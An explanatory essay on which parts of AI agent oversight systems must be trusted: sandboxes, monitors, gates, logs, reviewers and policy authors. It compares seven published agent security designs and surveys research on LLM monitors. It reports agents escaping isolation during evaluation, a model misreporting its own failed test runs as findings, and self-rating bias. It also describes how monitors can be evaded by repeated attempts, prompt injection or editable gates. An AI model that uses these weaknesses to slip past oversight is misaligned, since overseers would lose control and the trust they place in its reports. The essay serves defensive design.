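# Which parts of AI oversight systems are assumed to be trustworthy, and what happens when they are not

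## What it means for an oversight system to trust a part

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. It reads files, runs programs and acts on the results, sometimes for hours. People who use agents seldom read everything the agents do, so they build oversight systems to do some of the checking. An oversight system usually has a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what the agent can read, change or contact), a monitor (a model or program that reads the agent's work and scores or flags it), a log (a record of what the agent and the systems around it did) and a few people who review what the monitor selects.

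Any of these can go wrong. The overseers could add a second monitor to check the first, but then something has to check the second, and eventually they have to rely on a part that nothing checks. Computer security researchers faced this problem more than fifty years ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Much of the vocabulary dates from that work and what followed it.

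### A coding agent on a payments service

The running example is a company that uses a coding agent to maintain a service that takes card payments. The agent picks up a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests with tools inside a sandbox and submits a change. A monitor reads the change and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Changes that score 70 or more wait for a reviewer, an engineer who approves or rejects them. All other changes go into the live service without review. A log records the agent's commands, the changes, the scores and the reviewer's decisions.

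Suppose the agent submits 400 changes a week and 20 of them reach 70. A person reviews those 20, and only automated parts of the system protect the customers' money from the other 380.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a part is trusted if its failure can break security, however reliable the part is. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) gives the old usage, in which trusted components "are those that can hurt you". Engineers in the 1980s called a part trustworthy only if there was evidence that it would not fail. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (NIST, 2022), a guide from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction. It describes trust as a belief that something will meet expectations, whereas trustworthiness requires evidence, including evidence of how the thing holds up under adversity. The guide warns that trust without such evidence contributes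 significantly to risk.

The payments company began to trust its monitor when it first let low-scoring changes through unread, whether or not it had tested the monitor. Good tests could make the monitor trustworthy, but only for conditions like those of the tests. If the monitor did well on web-page code, the company would still know little about how well it handles code that rounds currency. Reducing the company's trust in the monitor is a separate task, which it could do by redesigning the system so that, for instance, an engineer reads every change to the account ledger, whatever its score.

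People easily shift from "trusted" to "trustworthy". Gollmann points out that the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, does this within a single glossary entry, which begins with components that have to behave as expected and ends with the trustworthiness of the whole platform.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted parts of a system together make up its *trusted computing base*. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines this as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. The official US definition, in NIST's glossary, is the totality of protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. The two definitions could easily lead readers to different lists of trusted parts. Nobody built the clock in the payments company's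 server as a protection mechanism, so a reader using NIST's definition might leave it out. The 1992 definition includes the clock if the oversight depends on it, and that is the definition used here.

Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* later added setup information to the hardware and software in the base. This information includes passwords, permissions, lists of trusted machines and the other "knobs and switches" that control what the programs do. Lampson also showed that the base depends on the policy. If the only rule for an office network is that its machines may browse the Web and do nothing else on the internet, the base is just the firewall and its settings. If another rule forbids running downloaded software, the base also includes the browsers and their settings. Similarly, when the payments company's rule is that the agent must not contact outside servers, the base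 is the sandbox and whatever it runs on. When the rule is that no harmful change may go live, the base also includes the monitor, the figure of 70 and the reviewer.

### The reference monitor

In the usual model of access control, a program asks to do something to a file or a device, and a guard decides whether to allow it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of the Air Force's panel, describes this guard as a *reference monitor* and sets three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

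- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the guard, its decisions are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard as the guard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

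Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the guard. If the operating system itself counted as the guard, then the guard had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. Testers had also already broken in several times, so the system did not resist tampering.

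The current US catalogue of security controls still repeats these requirements almost word for word in a control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*. However, none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes that control, not even the one for high-impact systems. *Kairos* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents, applies the same requirements to the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine.

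In the payments company's system, the gate does the job of a reference monitor. It is the short program that looks up a change's score and either lets the change into the live service or holds it. Despite its name, the company's monitor does not do this job on its own. To apply Anderson's requirements, the company can check whether every route into the live service passes through the gate, including urgent fixes, database scripts and the settings file that the service reads when it starts. It can also check whether the agent can edit the gate, which is possible if the gate's code sits in the repository that the agent maintains. The gate is small enough to meet the size requirement, since an engineer could read all of it in an afternoon.

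If the monitor is a language model, nobody can check it completely, yet the gate acts on its scores. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, call a trusted base that contains a model probabilistic, and think provable defences built on one may be impossible. If a monitor is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases it gets wrong. Even without searching, an attacker could succeed by repetition. If each harmful change had an independent 1% chance of getting past the monitor, a hundred attempts would get at least one through about 63% of the time.

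Keeping the gate separate from the monitor lets the company's engineers establish that no change with a score of 70 or more goes live without approval. But they still can't establish that harmful changes will score that high, and the system was meant to catch harmful changes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from security researchers in industry and universities, makes the same caveat about its own proposals, noting that a system can enforce its policy perfectly while the policy fails to capture what people intended.

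### What the trusted parts depend on

If the oversight holds only when the gate works, and the gate works only when the machine under it runs the gate's code faithfully, then the machine is a trusted part too, whatever anyone thinks of it. The same is true of whatever the machine depends on to run that code faithfully.

The logic is simple, but people still lose track of it. Anderson wrote down what the reference monitor took for granted: that the system could identify every user at all times, that someone protected the building, the storage media and the communication lines, and that the hardware worked. Others noticed their assumptions only later. *What Must We Trust?* (2015), an essay prompted by the discovery of malicious code in disk drives, describes networks of workstations that took critical files from a shared file server, which nobody counted as part of the trusted computing base.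 The essay adds that everyone had to trust the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, even though it was too large to be trustworthy. By then, according to the essay, "trusted computing base" had come to mean "that stuff we have to trust, even if we don't know what it is".

If a trusted part can check what it receives, the system does not have to trust the parts that supplied it. Lampson and colleagues give the example of a message with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. The recipient can fetch the message from any storage, over any network, and still know who signed it, so the storage and the network are no longer part of the trusted base. The key and the program that checks signatures must still be trusted, but this is an improvement because a key is a much smaller thing to protect than a network.

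The table below lists what the payments company trusts to keep harmful changes from going live and to let people discover and fix any that do. A typical diagram of the arrangement would show the first five rows.

| Trusted part | What the oversight needs from it |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | It confines the agent to the files and addresses the company meant to allow |
| Tools | Test results and file contents that reach the monitor or the reviewer are true |
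| Monitor | It gives harmful changes scores of 70 or more |
| Log | It holds every entry, unaltered and in the right order |
| Reviewer | The engineer reads the change, understands it and rejects it if it is harmful |
| Gate | It holds high-scoring changes until the reviewer approves them |
| Routes into the live service | All of them pass through the gate |
| Deployment step | It installs the same code that the monitor scored |
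| Host machine and its software | They run the sandbox, gate and monitor as written |
| Sandbox settings | They match what the company meant |
| Monitor's instructions and supplier | The model that answers today is the one the company tested, with the same instructions |
| Clock | It gives the right time to the log and to anything that expires |
| Credentials | Only the reviewer can approve as the reviewer |
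| Alarm threshold, and the person who sets it | The figure of 70 still suits the agent's present work |
| Review queue and alerts | They bring each high-scoring change to a person in time |
| Administrators | They use their power over the other parts properly |
| People who respond | They can stop the agent and undo a change |
| Tests of the monitor | They resemble the work the monitor now reads |

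The clock seems to be the oddest entry, but it is needed to enforce time limits on credentials. Lampson and colleagues' system stores the fact that a certain key speaks for a certain person for a limited time, then looks it up again, so that a stolen key does not stay valid forever. If the clock at the payments company runs slow, or someone sets it back, a credential that should have expired keeps working, and an investigator who later reads the log may put events in the wrong order.

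The threshold is more worrying. Suppose the reviewer complains about the queue and a manager raises the threshold from 70 to 85. The code is the same and the monitor is as accurate as before. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless changes that the monitor sends to the reviewer, goes down. The miss rate, the share of harmful changes that it fails to send, stays the same or goes up. Lampson called setup "usually wrong" and expected settings like this to be the weak point of most systems. Programmers write the code once, but every installation has its own setup, usually done by less skilled people with poor documentation.

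Each person in the table can cause oversight to fail in a different way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes between a user who approves a request without understanding it, an administrator who writes too permissive a policy, and a developer who leaves a bug in the guard that lets some requests escape the check. At the payments company, these would be the reviewer, the manager who sets the threshold, and whoever wrote the gate. A diagram with one box for "human oversight" accounts for the reviewer at most and omits the other two.

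### How a part fails

A part is fail-secure if its failure blocks permitted actions but allows no forbidden ones, and fail-open if its failure lets forbidden actions through. Lampson and colleagues used the idea of failing secure to decide which parts can stay outside the trusted computing base. If a part can fail only by blocking actions, its failures may inconvenience the business but cannot break security, so the part does not need to be trusted for security.

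A small choice by the programmer can determine whether a failure blocks changes or lets them through. Suppose the server that runs the monitor crashes, so new changes get no score. If the gate admits only changes with a score below 70, it blocks all of them, and the crash is fail-secure. If the gate instead holds only changes with a score of 70 or more, it lets them all through, and unexamined code enters the payments service until somebody notices.

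A failure may go unnoticed for a long time if it is silent, meaning that it produces no sign that anything is wrong. Fail-open failures tend to be silent, for a reason Lampson observed in ordinary offices. People with too little access can't work and complain at once, but too much access goes undetected until an audit or an obvious attack. With AI agents, even wrongly blocked actions may be harder to notice, because an agent may just try another way of finishing the task without complaining to anyone.

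Whether a part fails open or closed is separate from whether anyone notices, and a designer can make a failure easier to notice without changing its direction. A gate that opens when the monitor crashes but alerts an engineer fails open, but not silently. For what NIST calls protective failure, the system has to recognise that it is in an insecure state, or about to enter one, before it can halt or recover. By contrast, the Trusted Computing Group's glossary, as Gollmann reports it, defines "roots of trust" as components that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect it when they don't.

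If every part were fail-secure, a monitor outage could block an urgent repair to the payments service on the busiest shopping day of the year. NIST accepts that other objectives may require a system to keep running in a less than fully secure state, and asks that the policy provide for it. The company would probably give an engineer an emergency switch that skips the gate. Under Anderson's rule about programs that escape the check, the switch and the engineer would then be trusted parts, and both would need to be added to the table.

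### Why a part fails

A part can fail through honest error, which is the case people most often picture. For example, the monitor might read a change that rounds fractions of a cent the wrong way, notice nothing odd and give it a score of 12. An outsider can also compromise a part. If a thief steals the reviewer's credentials, an approval no longer shows that the reviewer approved the change. A part can also work against its overseers without an outsider's help. An administrator could raise the threshold to hide a fraud, or training could leave a monitor model tending to pass changes that it has correctly recognised as harmful.

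Anderson already distinguished between accidents, penetration from outside and malicious users with legitimate access, and complained that commercial designers had planned only for accidents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a very similar distinction for agents between model errors, external manipulation and misaligned objectives. As an example of agents exploiting the systems meant to confine them, it cites an incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI got past their isolation and compromised systems there and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

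The same paper argues that enforcement should hold whatever the cause. That seems right for an untrusted part, since the gate's job doesn't depend on why the agent wrote a bad change. For a trusted part, the cause matters because it determines what would count as evidence that the part is trustworthy. To test for honest errors, the company can run the monitor on a large sample of realistic changes and measure its miss rate. But that rate doesn't show how well the monitor would hold up against attackers. Lampson points out that systems with many happy users often contain thousands of bugs, because ordinary use takes a system through very few of its possible states, and attackers steer it towards the others. The company can hire its own attackers, but Anderson thought this would prove little. The owners learn of some flaws if the hired team breaks in, but if it fails, they can conclude only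 that the system's security is unknown.

Tests are least useful when a part works against its overseers, since it could do well on every test and still fail them in use. Anderson's remedy was to control who made the part. People with full clearance would write the security functions in a secure environment and keep them in a few modules, so that nobody could add a hidden way around the checks. The payments company could follow that advice for its gate, but not in the same way for a monitor that is a language model, because the model's behaviour comes largely from training rather than from code that a cleared engineer wrote.

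## What published agent designs list as trusted

People who design security systems for agents usually state which parts they assume are trustworthy. Seven designs published between December 2025 and September 2026 include statements detailed enough to compare.

Four of the published designs put a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes Trinity, in which the model can only propose actions from a fixed list, and a program with fixed rules allows or refuses each one. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds filters on what the model reads and remembers, and has the operating system limit what each tool can reach. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) tries to stop agents from gaining new permissions when they pick up new tools and skills as they work. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management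 (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what any such checkpoint must do, whoever builds it.

The other three focus more on records and on the machines that agents run on. *Right to History*, by a different Zhang (2026), presents PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on their owner's computer. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) is meant to let outsiders check that an output came from a particular agent, even if the person running the agent wants to fake it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, a system designed to protect agents from the company whose cloud computers they run on.

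In the table, "untrusted" means the design is supposed to hold even if the part misbehaves. "Partly trusted" means only some of the part is trusted, or the part is trusted only after a check. "Not mentioned" means the paper's statement of trust leaves the part out, even if the design uses it.

| Part | PunkGo | Agent libOS | Trinity | AgentKernel | AARM | VET | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
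| Model | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Partly trusted | Untrusted | Trusted | Partly trusted |
| Tools | Untrusted | Partly trusted | Partly trusted | Untrusted | Partly trusted | Trusted | Partly trusted |
| Operating system and hardware | Trusted | Trusted | Not mentioned | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Partly trusted |
| Log | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Not mentioned | Trusted | Untrusted | Partly trusted |
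| Policy author | Not mentioned | Trusted | Not mentioned | Partly trusted | Trusted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Human approver | Not mentioned | Trusted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Partly trusted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A few of these marks are judgement calls. In Trinity, Bhattarai and Vu trust the adapters that turn an approved action into a call to a tool, but don't say whether they trust the tools themselves. AgentKernel doesn't trust the agent's own model, but it does trust the models that serve as some of its safeguards. Omega treats models and tools as untrusted until it has measured them, which means computing a fingerprint of each one so that users can check it is the version they expected. Bodea and colleagues then assume that each one behaves as measured. A model that matches its fingerprint can still make mistakes, which Omega tries to contain with separate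 rules.

The evidence for the components marked "trusted" varies widely. Zhang calls PunkGo's core a "verified kernel", but supports its guarantees with proof sketches and a handful of tests, and leaves machine-checked proof for later. The Omega team ran its experiments without the hardware privilege levels meant to keep agents away from the trusted software, because the prototype lacked them. Trinity gives targets, such as no forbidden tool calls, but no test results. In the main test of Agent libOS, Zhang counted 0 unauthorised effects out of 119, but cautions that the results describe the configuration tested and not a general rate.

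### Who runs the computer

The designs differ most on whether to trust the machine that runs the agent. PunkGo, Agent libOS, AgentKernel and AARM all depend on a trustworthy operating system. Someone with full administrative access to a machine running PunkGo could stop the program, rewrite the stored records and rebuild the hashes that are supposed to reveal tampering. Zhang's threat model excludes such a person, but Grigor and colleagues treat that person as the main adversary. They assume that whoever hosts the agent may swap its model, alter its inputs or invent its outputs.

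Both positions make sense because the designs protect different people. PunkGo's user owns the computer and wants protection from the agent. VET is for someone like an investor in a trading agent, who wants to know that the operator isn't secretly making the trades himself. As Lampson showed, the trusted base depends on the policy, so a list that suits one purpose may not suit another. The payments company could reasonably accept AARM's list for supervising a coding agent on its own servers. If a bank then asked for proof of what the agent had done, the company would be the untrusted host, and the bank would need something closer to VET.

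VET doesn't trust the host, so it has to trust the companies that supply the model and the tools. It also relies on a notary, a third party that takes part in the encrypted connection between the host and a supplier and signs a record of the exchange without seeing its contents. Grigor and colleagues prove that if each component has a sound proof of what it did, the combined proof is also sound, but only against attackers that every component proof can withstand. The proofs show where an answer came from, not whether it is correct. If a price service sends the trading agent a wrong price, the proof will correctly show that the agent received that price.

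The paper also puts collusion between the host and these suppliers out of scope. This is a large exclusion, because a model supplier that cooperated with the host could return whatever answer the host wanted, and the proof would still pass, since the answer did come from the supplier. The exclusion is easier to accept when the host and the supplier are unrelated than when one company owns both.

### Models as gatekeepers

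Bhattarai and Vu keep all language models out of Trinity's trusted base. A model receives its instructions and the text of, say, a web page as one stream of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Nothing in the stream reliably marks where each piece came from, so a model can tell instructions from data only by their content, which an attacker can write. They state as a theorem that for any learned classifier that works this way, there is some hostile text that the classifier will treat as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability. They apply the same argument to guard models that read the same stream.

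The theorem shows only that the probability of failure is non-zero, which could mean one in a billion, and the proof sketch gives no way to estimate the real figure. A guard model could still have a miss rate low enough to be useful, though not a guaranteed rate of zero. Bhattarai and Vu accept that trained defences can reduce attacks, but they argue that a low rate is little reassurance when one success can leak a company's credentials.

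AgentKernel's trusted base includes two classifier models. One screens incoming text for attempts to manipulate the agent. The other judges whether an unclear or high-impact action fits the user's goal, and runs only on cases that fixed checks refer to it. Zou and colleagues omit both from the trusted base in their threat model and add them only in the limitations, where they concede that the classifiers' robustness against attack is "not yet characterized" for this kind of work.

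They also argue that security does not degrade when a model errs, because the main path uses fixed rules, but they later concede that a classifier's failure could spread to other safeguards. The concession seems more accurate. The second classifier's judgement can help determine the list of files and network addresses that a tool may use, and the operating system then enforces that list whether or not it is correct. The damage is limited because the list can never go beyond the maximum permissions in the agent's signed credentials.

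In AARM, the agent's model is untrusted but the checkpoint is trusted. Part of the checkpoint relies on a learned measure of the distance between the user's request and the agent's action. It compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent the meaning of a text. In Errico's example, a user asks for a sales summary for the leadership team, and the agent queries the customer database and then tries to email an outside partner. If the distance is large, the checkpoint can refuse the action or refer it to a person.

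AARM may also allow an action that its policy refuses by default, such as deleting database records, if the context suggests that the user asked for it. If AARM misjudges the context, it lets through an action that the fixed policy would have stopped.

Agent libOS has an optional classifier with less power. It is off by default, and it can send a request to a person or hold back an automatic approval, but it can't supply a missing permission. If it misses something, the fixed checks still apply, and if it raises a false alarm, somebody has more to read. By the test Lampson and colleagues used, this classifier mostly doesn't need to be trusted for security. The exception is a mode in which the system can approve a few low-risk operations, such as reading a file, that would otherwise wait for a person. If the classifier misses something in that mode, nobody reviews the operation. A miss by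 the payments company's monitor has the same result for any change it scores.

### Whether a fixed rule is safer than a model

Trinity's gate is a function that takes a proposed action, its parameters and its context, and returns "allow" or "deny". Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the function is correct, contains no language model and covers every action, then nothing the agent's model writes can cause a denied action. The theorem is true almost by definition, but it is useful because it shows what must still be trusted: the people who wrote and implemented the function, and whatever supplied the parameters and the context.

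Engineers can read fixed rules, which give the same answer to the same inputs and can't be swayed by persuasive text. A rule against writing to the ledger will stop every such write that reaches the gate. But it won't stop an agent from rounding a fee wrongly in a file that the agent is allowed to edit, so its miss rate for harmful changes of this kind is 100%. Bhattarai and Vu say that they aim to prevent unauthorised actions and leave harm done through authorised ones to other safeguards.

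Rules also depend on accurate facts. One of Trinity's example rules forbids emailing text labelled confidential, which works only if the label stays attached to the information. Errico points out that a model may summarise or paraphrase data before sending it, which makes the data's origin hard to trace.

Zou and colleagues give the example of a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. The cautious method gives the whole session the worst label on each scale, so everything in it counts as both untrusted and secret, and the agent can hardly use any of it. AgentKernel instead labels each remembered item according to the sources that support it. This keeps the memory usable, but hostile text that obscures which sources support an item can produce labels that are too lenient. Rules that rely on those labels will then allow things they were written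 to forbid.

Sometimes the facts come from the agent itself. An agent in PunkGo runs programs outside the kernel and then reports the results. The kernel checks that each report has the right format and "records what the actor claims", so a tamper-evident log can still contain a false claim. If the payments company wrote a rule that changes must pass tests before going live, it would have to make sure that something other than the agent reported the test results.

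Omega also relies on whoever writes a policy to write it correctly. One of its example policies is meant to stop an agent from buying an item more than once, but as printed it permits the function `buy_item` and counts calls to `but_item`. This is probably just a typo in the paper. In a live system, the same error would either remove the limit or block every purchase, depending on how the policy software treats a function that doesn't exist.

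Writing strict rules reduces the risk that a rule is too lenient, but strict rules block legitimate work. Bhattarai and Vu aim to wrongly block less than 5% of cases. At 5%, the payments company's gate would wrongly block 20 of the 400 weekly changes, as many as the reviewer reads now. Somebody would have to release those changes or loosen the rule. Trinity has an operation for removing a confidential label, but the example policies don't say who may order it.

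A fixed rule is safer only when the gate can check the facts directly, such as which file a change touches, which address a message goes to or how many purchases the agent has made. A person or a model has to judge whether a change is harmful or is what the user wanted. The rule can only act on that judgement, so that person or model is still a trusted part of the system.

### The people the lists leave out

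Only two of the seven designs plainly include the people who write the policies in the trusted base. Errico lists the process of writing policy among the trusted parts and wants all these parts protected as critical infrastructure. Agent libOS relies on whoever sets up the host system to write the limits for each task. Bhattarai and Vu describe Trinity as enforcing policies "that humans specify", but its trusted base doesn't include those humans. In Omega, the companies that supply agents write some of the policies, and Bodea and colleagues warn that these companies may introduce weak points through their prompts and model adjustments.

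Zou and colleagues have the most developed answer to careless authors. They observe that ordinary policy software fails open when the policy is too generous, because the policy is the authority and the system has nothing to check it against. In AgentKernel, the permissions that take effect are those that appear in all the applicable policies:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is what the agent's developer allows, S_ops is what the operator allows and S_ctx is what the current context allows. Suppose the developer of the coding agent allows it to edit code and run tests, and a careless manager at the payments company allows everything, including changes to the ledger. The agent still can't change the ledger, because a permission takes effect only if the developer, the operator and the context all allow it.

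Taking the intersection of the developer's and manager's limits is an improvement, but it works best when the two set their limits independently. If the manager copied generous limits from the developer, the intersection would be just as generous. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume the policy is correct, and they leave open who should write an agent's limits.

Even fewer of the lists include approvers. Five of the seven leave them out, and in four of those five (all but VET) a person's approval can decide whether an action goes ahead. In one attack considered for Omega, a user asks an agent to transfer 125 dollars, and hidden text tells the agent to add 1,000. The example policy doesn't check the amount but requires the user's permission to call the transfer function, so the last safeguard is a person the trust statement leaves out.

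PunkGo has a related gap. Its approval screen is in a software layer that Zhang lists as untrusted, and that layer reaches the kernel only through the agents' layer, which is also untrusted. The kernel therefore needs a reliable way to distinguish the owner's approval from one an agent made up.

Agent libOS trusts the human operator whenever the system accepts an approval, while AARM trusts approvers only in part, because somebody could deceive or coerce them. But approvers have less power in Agent libOS, so a deceived one could probably do less damage there. Approval in Agent libOS is one of several conditions that must all hold, so it can't make up for a missing permission. When sensitive data needs a special release, the approval covers one exact message to one recipient, once. In AARM, an approver can release an action that the policy refuses by default, and the specification leaves the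 deception of approvers to staff training and other outside measures.

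## The model that judges the agent's work

At the payments company, the monitor's score determines which changes a person reads. Nobody can check a language model as completely as an engineer can check the gate, so the company has to rely on what people know about how such models behave as judges.

### From the agent's work to a flag

A monitor's designers have to choose what it reads. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the monitor is a classifier that approves the agent's commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier is itself a Claude model, and it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent wants to run). Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because attackers may have planted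 instructions in them.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's prose or the tool results, so if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. But when Anthropic included the prose and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of harmful actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

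Anthropic later gave the classifier more to read, and this time it improved. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by adding facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The two results are compatible if the source of the extra material matters, since the agent writes its own explanations, while ordinary software can check whether a repository is public.

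Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check by the classifier, since people can review the edits later through version control. An edit that introduced a rounding error into the payments company's fee code would therefore not reach the classifier.

A monitor can't detect a fault that its input doesn't show, but a careless test can make it seem to. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A mid-sized model that read only the request and the reply therefore saw the same input in the faulty and correct runs. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, and flagged the correct ones just as often. To account for this, Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on the correct runs from the rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero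 here. The difference was 0.69 when the model could read every step but was told to judge only the reply, and a perfect 1.00 when it was told to check each step.

Some monitors also gather their own evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines this type of judge as one that carries out explicit checks, such as opening a file or querying the state of a system, and uses the results in its verdict. The company's monitor could check what else in the code depends on a changed function, but the company would then have to trust the tools the monitor uses for this.

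The monitor then has to score how suspicious the change is. One method is to ask the model for a score several times and take the average, because a model may score the same input differently each time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses this method for its locally run models, with five samples each. For specialised guard models, the score is instead the probability that the model assigns to its verdict token. Either kind of score can be used to rank changes by suspicion, but a score of 70 doesn't mean that a change has a 70% chance of being harmful.

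Somebody sets the threshold that turns scores into flags. The same benchmark uses the threshold that catches as many harmful cases as possible while flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. At the payments company, a 10% false alarm rate would send the reviewer about 40 changes a week, twice the present number. In practice, the reviewer's time may well determine the threshold, and the company then has to accept the resulting miss rate.

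Anthropic uses two stages to improve this trade-off. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons at length about the same input in the second stage. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
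| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% amounts to about nine misses, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

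Suppose these rates applied to 10,000 changes at the payments company, 10 of them harmful. Adding the second stage would spare the reviewer about 810 false alarms and let through about one more harmful change. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful change would do, which the monitor's designers can't decide for the company.

At the payments company, a flag puts the change in a queue. In auto mode, it blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent, which then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the program stops if nobody is there. False alarms do little harm under this arrangement, because the agent usually tries something else. But the extra attempts also give an agent that is set on a harmful action more chances to get past the classifier. If the classifier had a 17% chance of missing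 each attempt, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts at the same thing are probably not independent.

### Too weak to scheme, or tested

People usually trust a judging model for one of two reasons. Either they think it is too weak to scheme (to deliberately work against its overseers while hiding it), or they have tested it and it did well.

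A weak model is attractive as a monitor because tests are worst at detecting scheming. To do well on every test and still let harmful changes through in deployment, a monitor would have to recognise those changes, see that approving them served some aim, work out whether it was being tested, and hide all of this. If a small model fails at much simpler planning, it probably can't do this either, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

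A monitor also has to understand a change to judge it, and weaker models understand less. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how well twelve models judge code. The models wrote solutions to 177 programming problems, then judged whether solutions passed each of 5,685 tests. Their judgments were checked against the actual test results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, was right 46% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Size alone predicted accuracy poorly, since a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 65% and another with 30 billion scored 79%.

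*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examines why LLM judges assess code incorrectly. When judges passed faulty code, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that they overlooked a bug, such as a missing check that the description had explicitly asked for. In 19% of the cases where they rejected correct code, they had misread what the code did.

Some models may still be strong enough to judge the payments company's changes and too weak to scheme, since spotting a rounding error takes less capability than planning a long deception. But as the agent takes on harder work, the monitor needs to understand more. At some point the company will have to either accept a monitor that doesn't understand the work well enough or stop assuming that the monitor is too weak to scheme.

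Choosing the strongest model available doesn't guarantee understanding either. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

A model can misjudge its own results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. A monitor that reasoned this way could mistake a badly configured test run for evidence about the code. However, coding was among the tasks the models did better, so a monitor of code may be more reliable than a monitor of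 research.

Testing can support trust in a model of any strength, and Anthropic relies on testing for auto mode. But model judges have biases that a test can easily fail to check for.

### Going easy on its own work

When the same model writes the code and judges it, the simplest setup is to ask it for a rating at the end of the conversation in which it did the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes the judge less accurate.

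The researchers studied ten models across several tasks. In one task, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how correct the patches were. The researchers then ran the projects' own tests to see which patches worked. In the baseline condition, they gave the model its patch in a new conversation, presented as material from a user. In the other conditions, the model rated the patch in the same response that contained it, or in the next turn of the same conversation.

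The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. The monitor therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a new conversation and about 11 in 100 in the same response. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so the monitor became worse at identifying the patches the company would most need it to catch.

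The effect was larger in some other tests. In one, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve an insecure patch that the model had written after following planted instructions. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own earlier action. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently help.

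The monitor's AUROC dropped only when the model rated patches it had just written itself. When it rated patches from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99, even in the formats where the drop occurred. Developers who tested the monitor on a fixed set of examples would therefore overestimate it and might choose the wrong threshold.

Copying the work into a new conversation avoids most of the problem. Khullar and colleagues suggest that developers may be tempted to ask a follow-up question in the agent's session instead, because that is easier to build and can reuse the session's computation. Auto mode's classifier reads a stripped-down transcript rather than continuing the agent's conversation, so it should largely avoid this bias. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be after hours of work.

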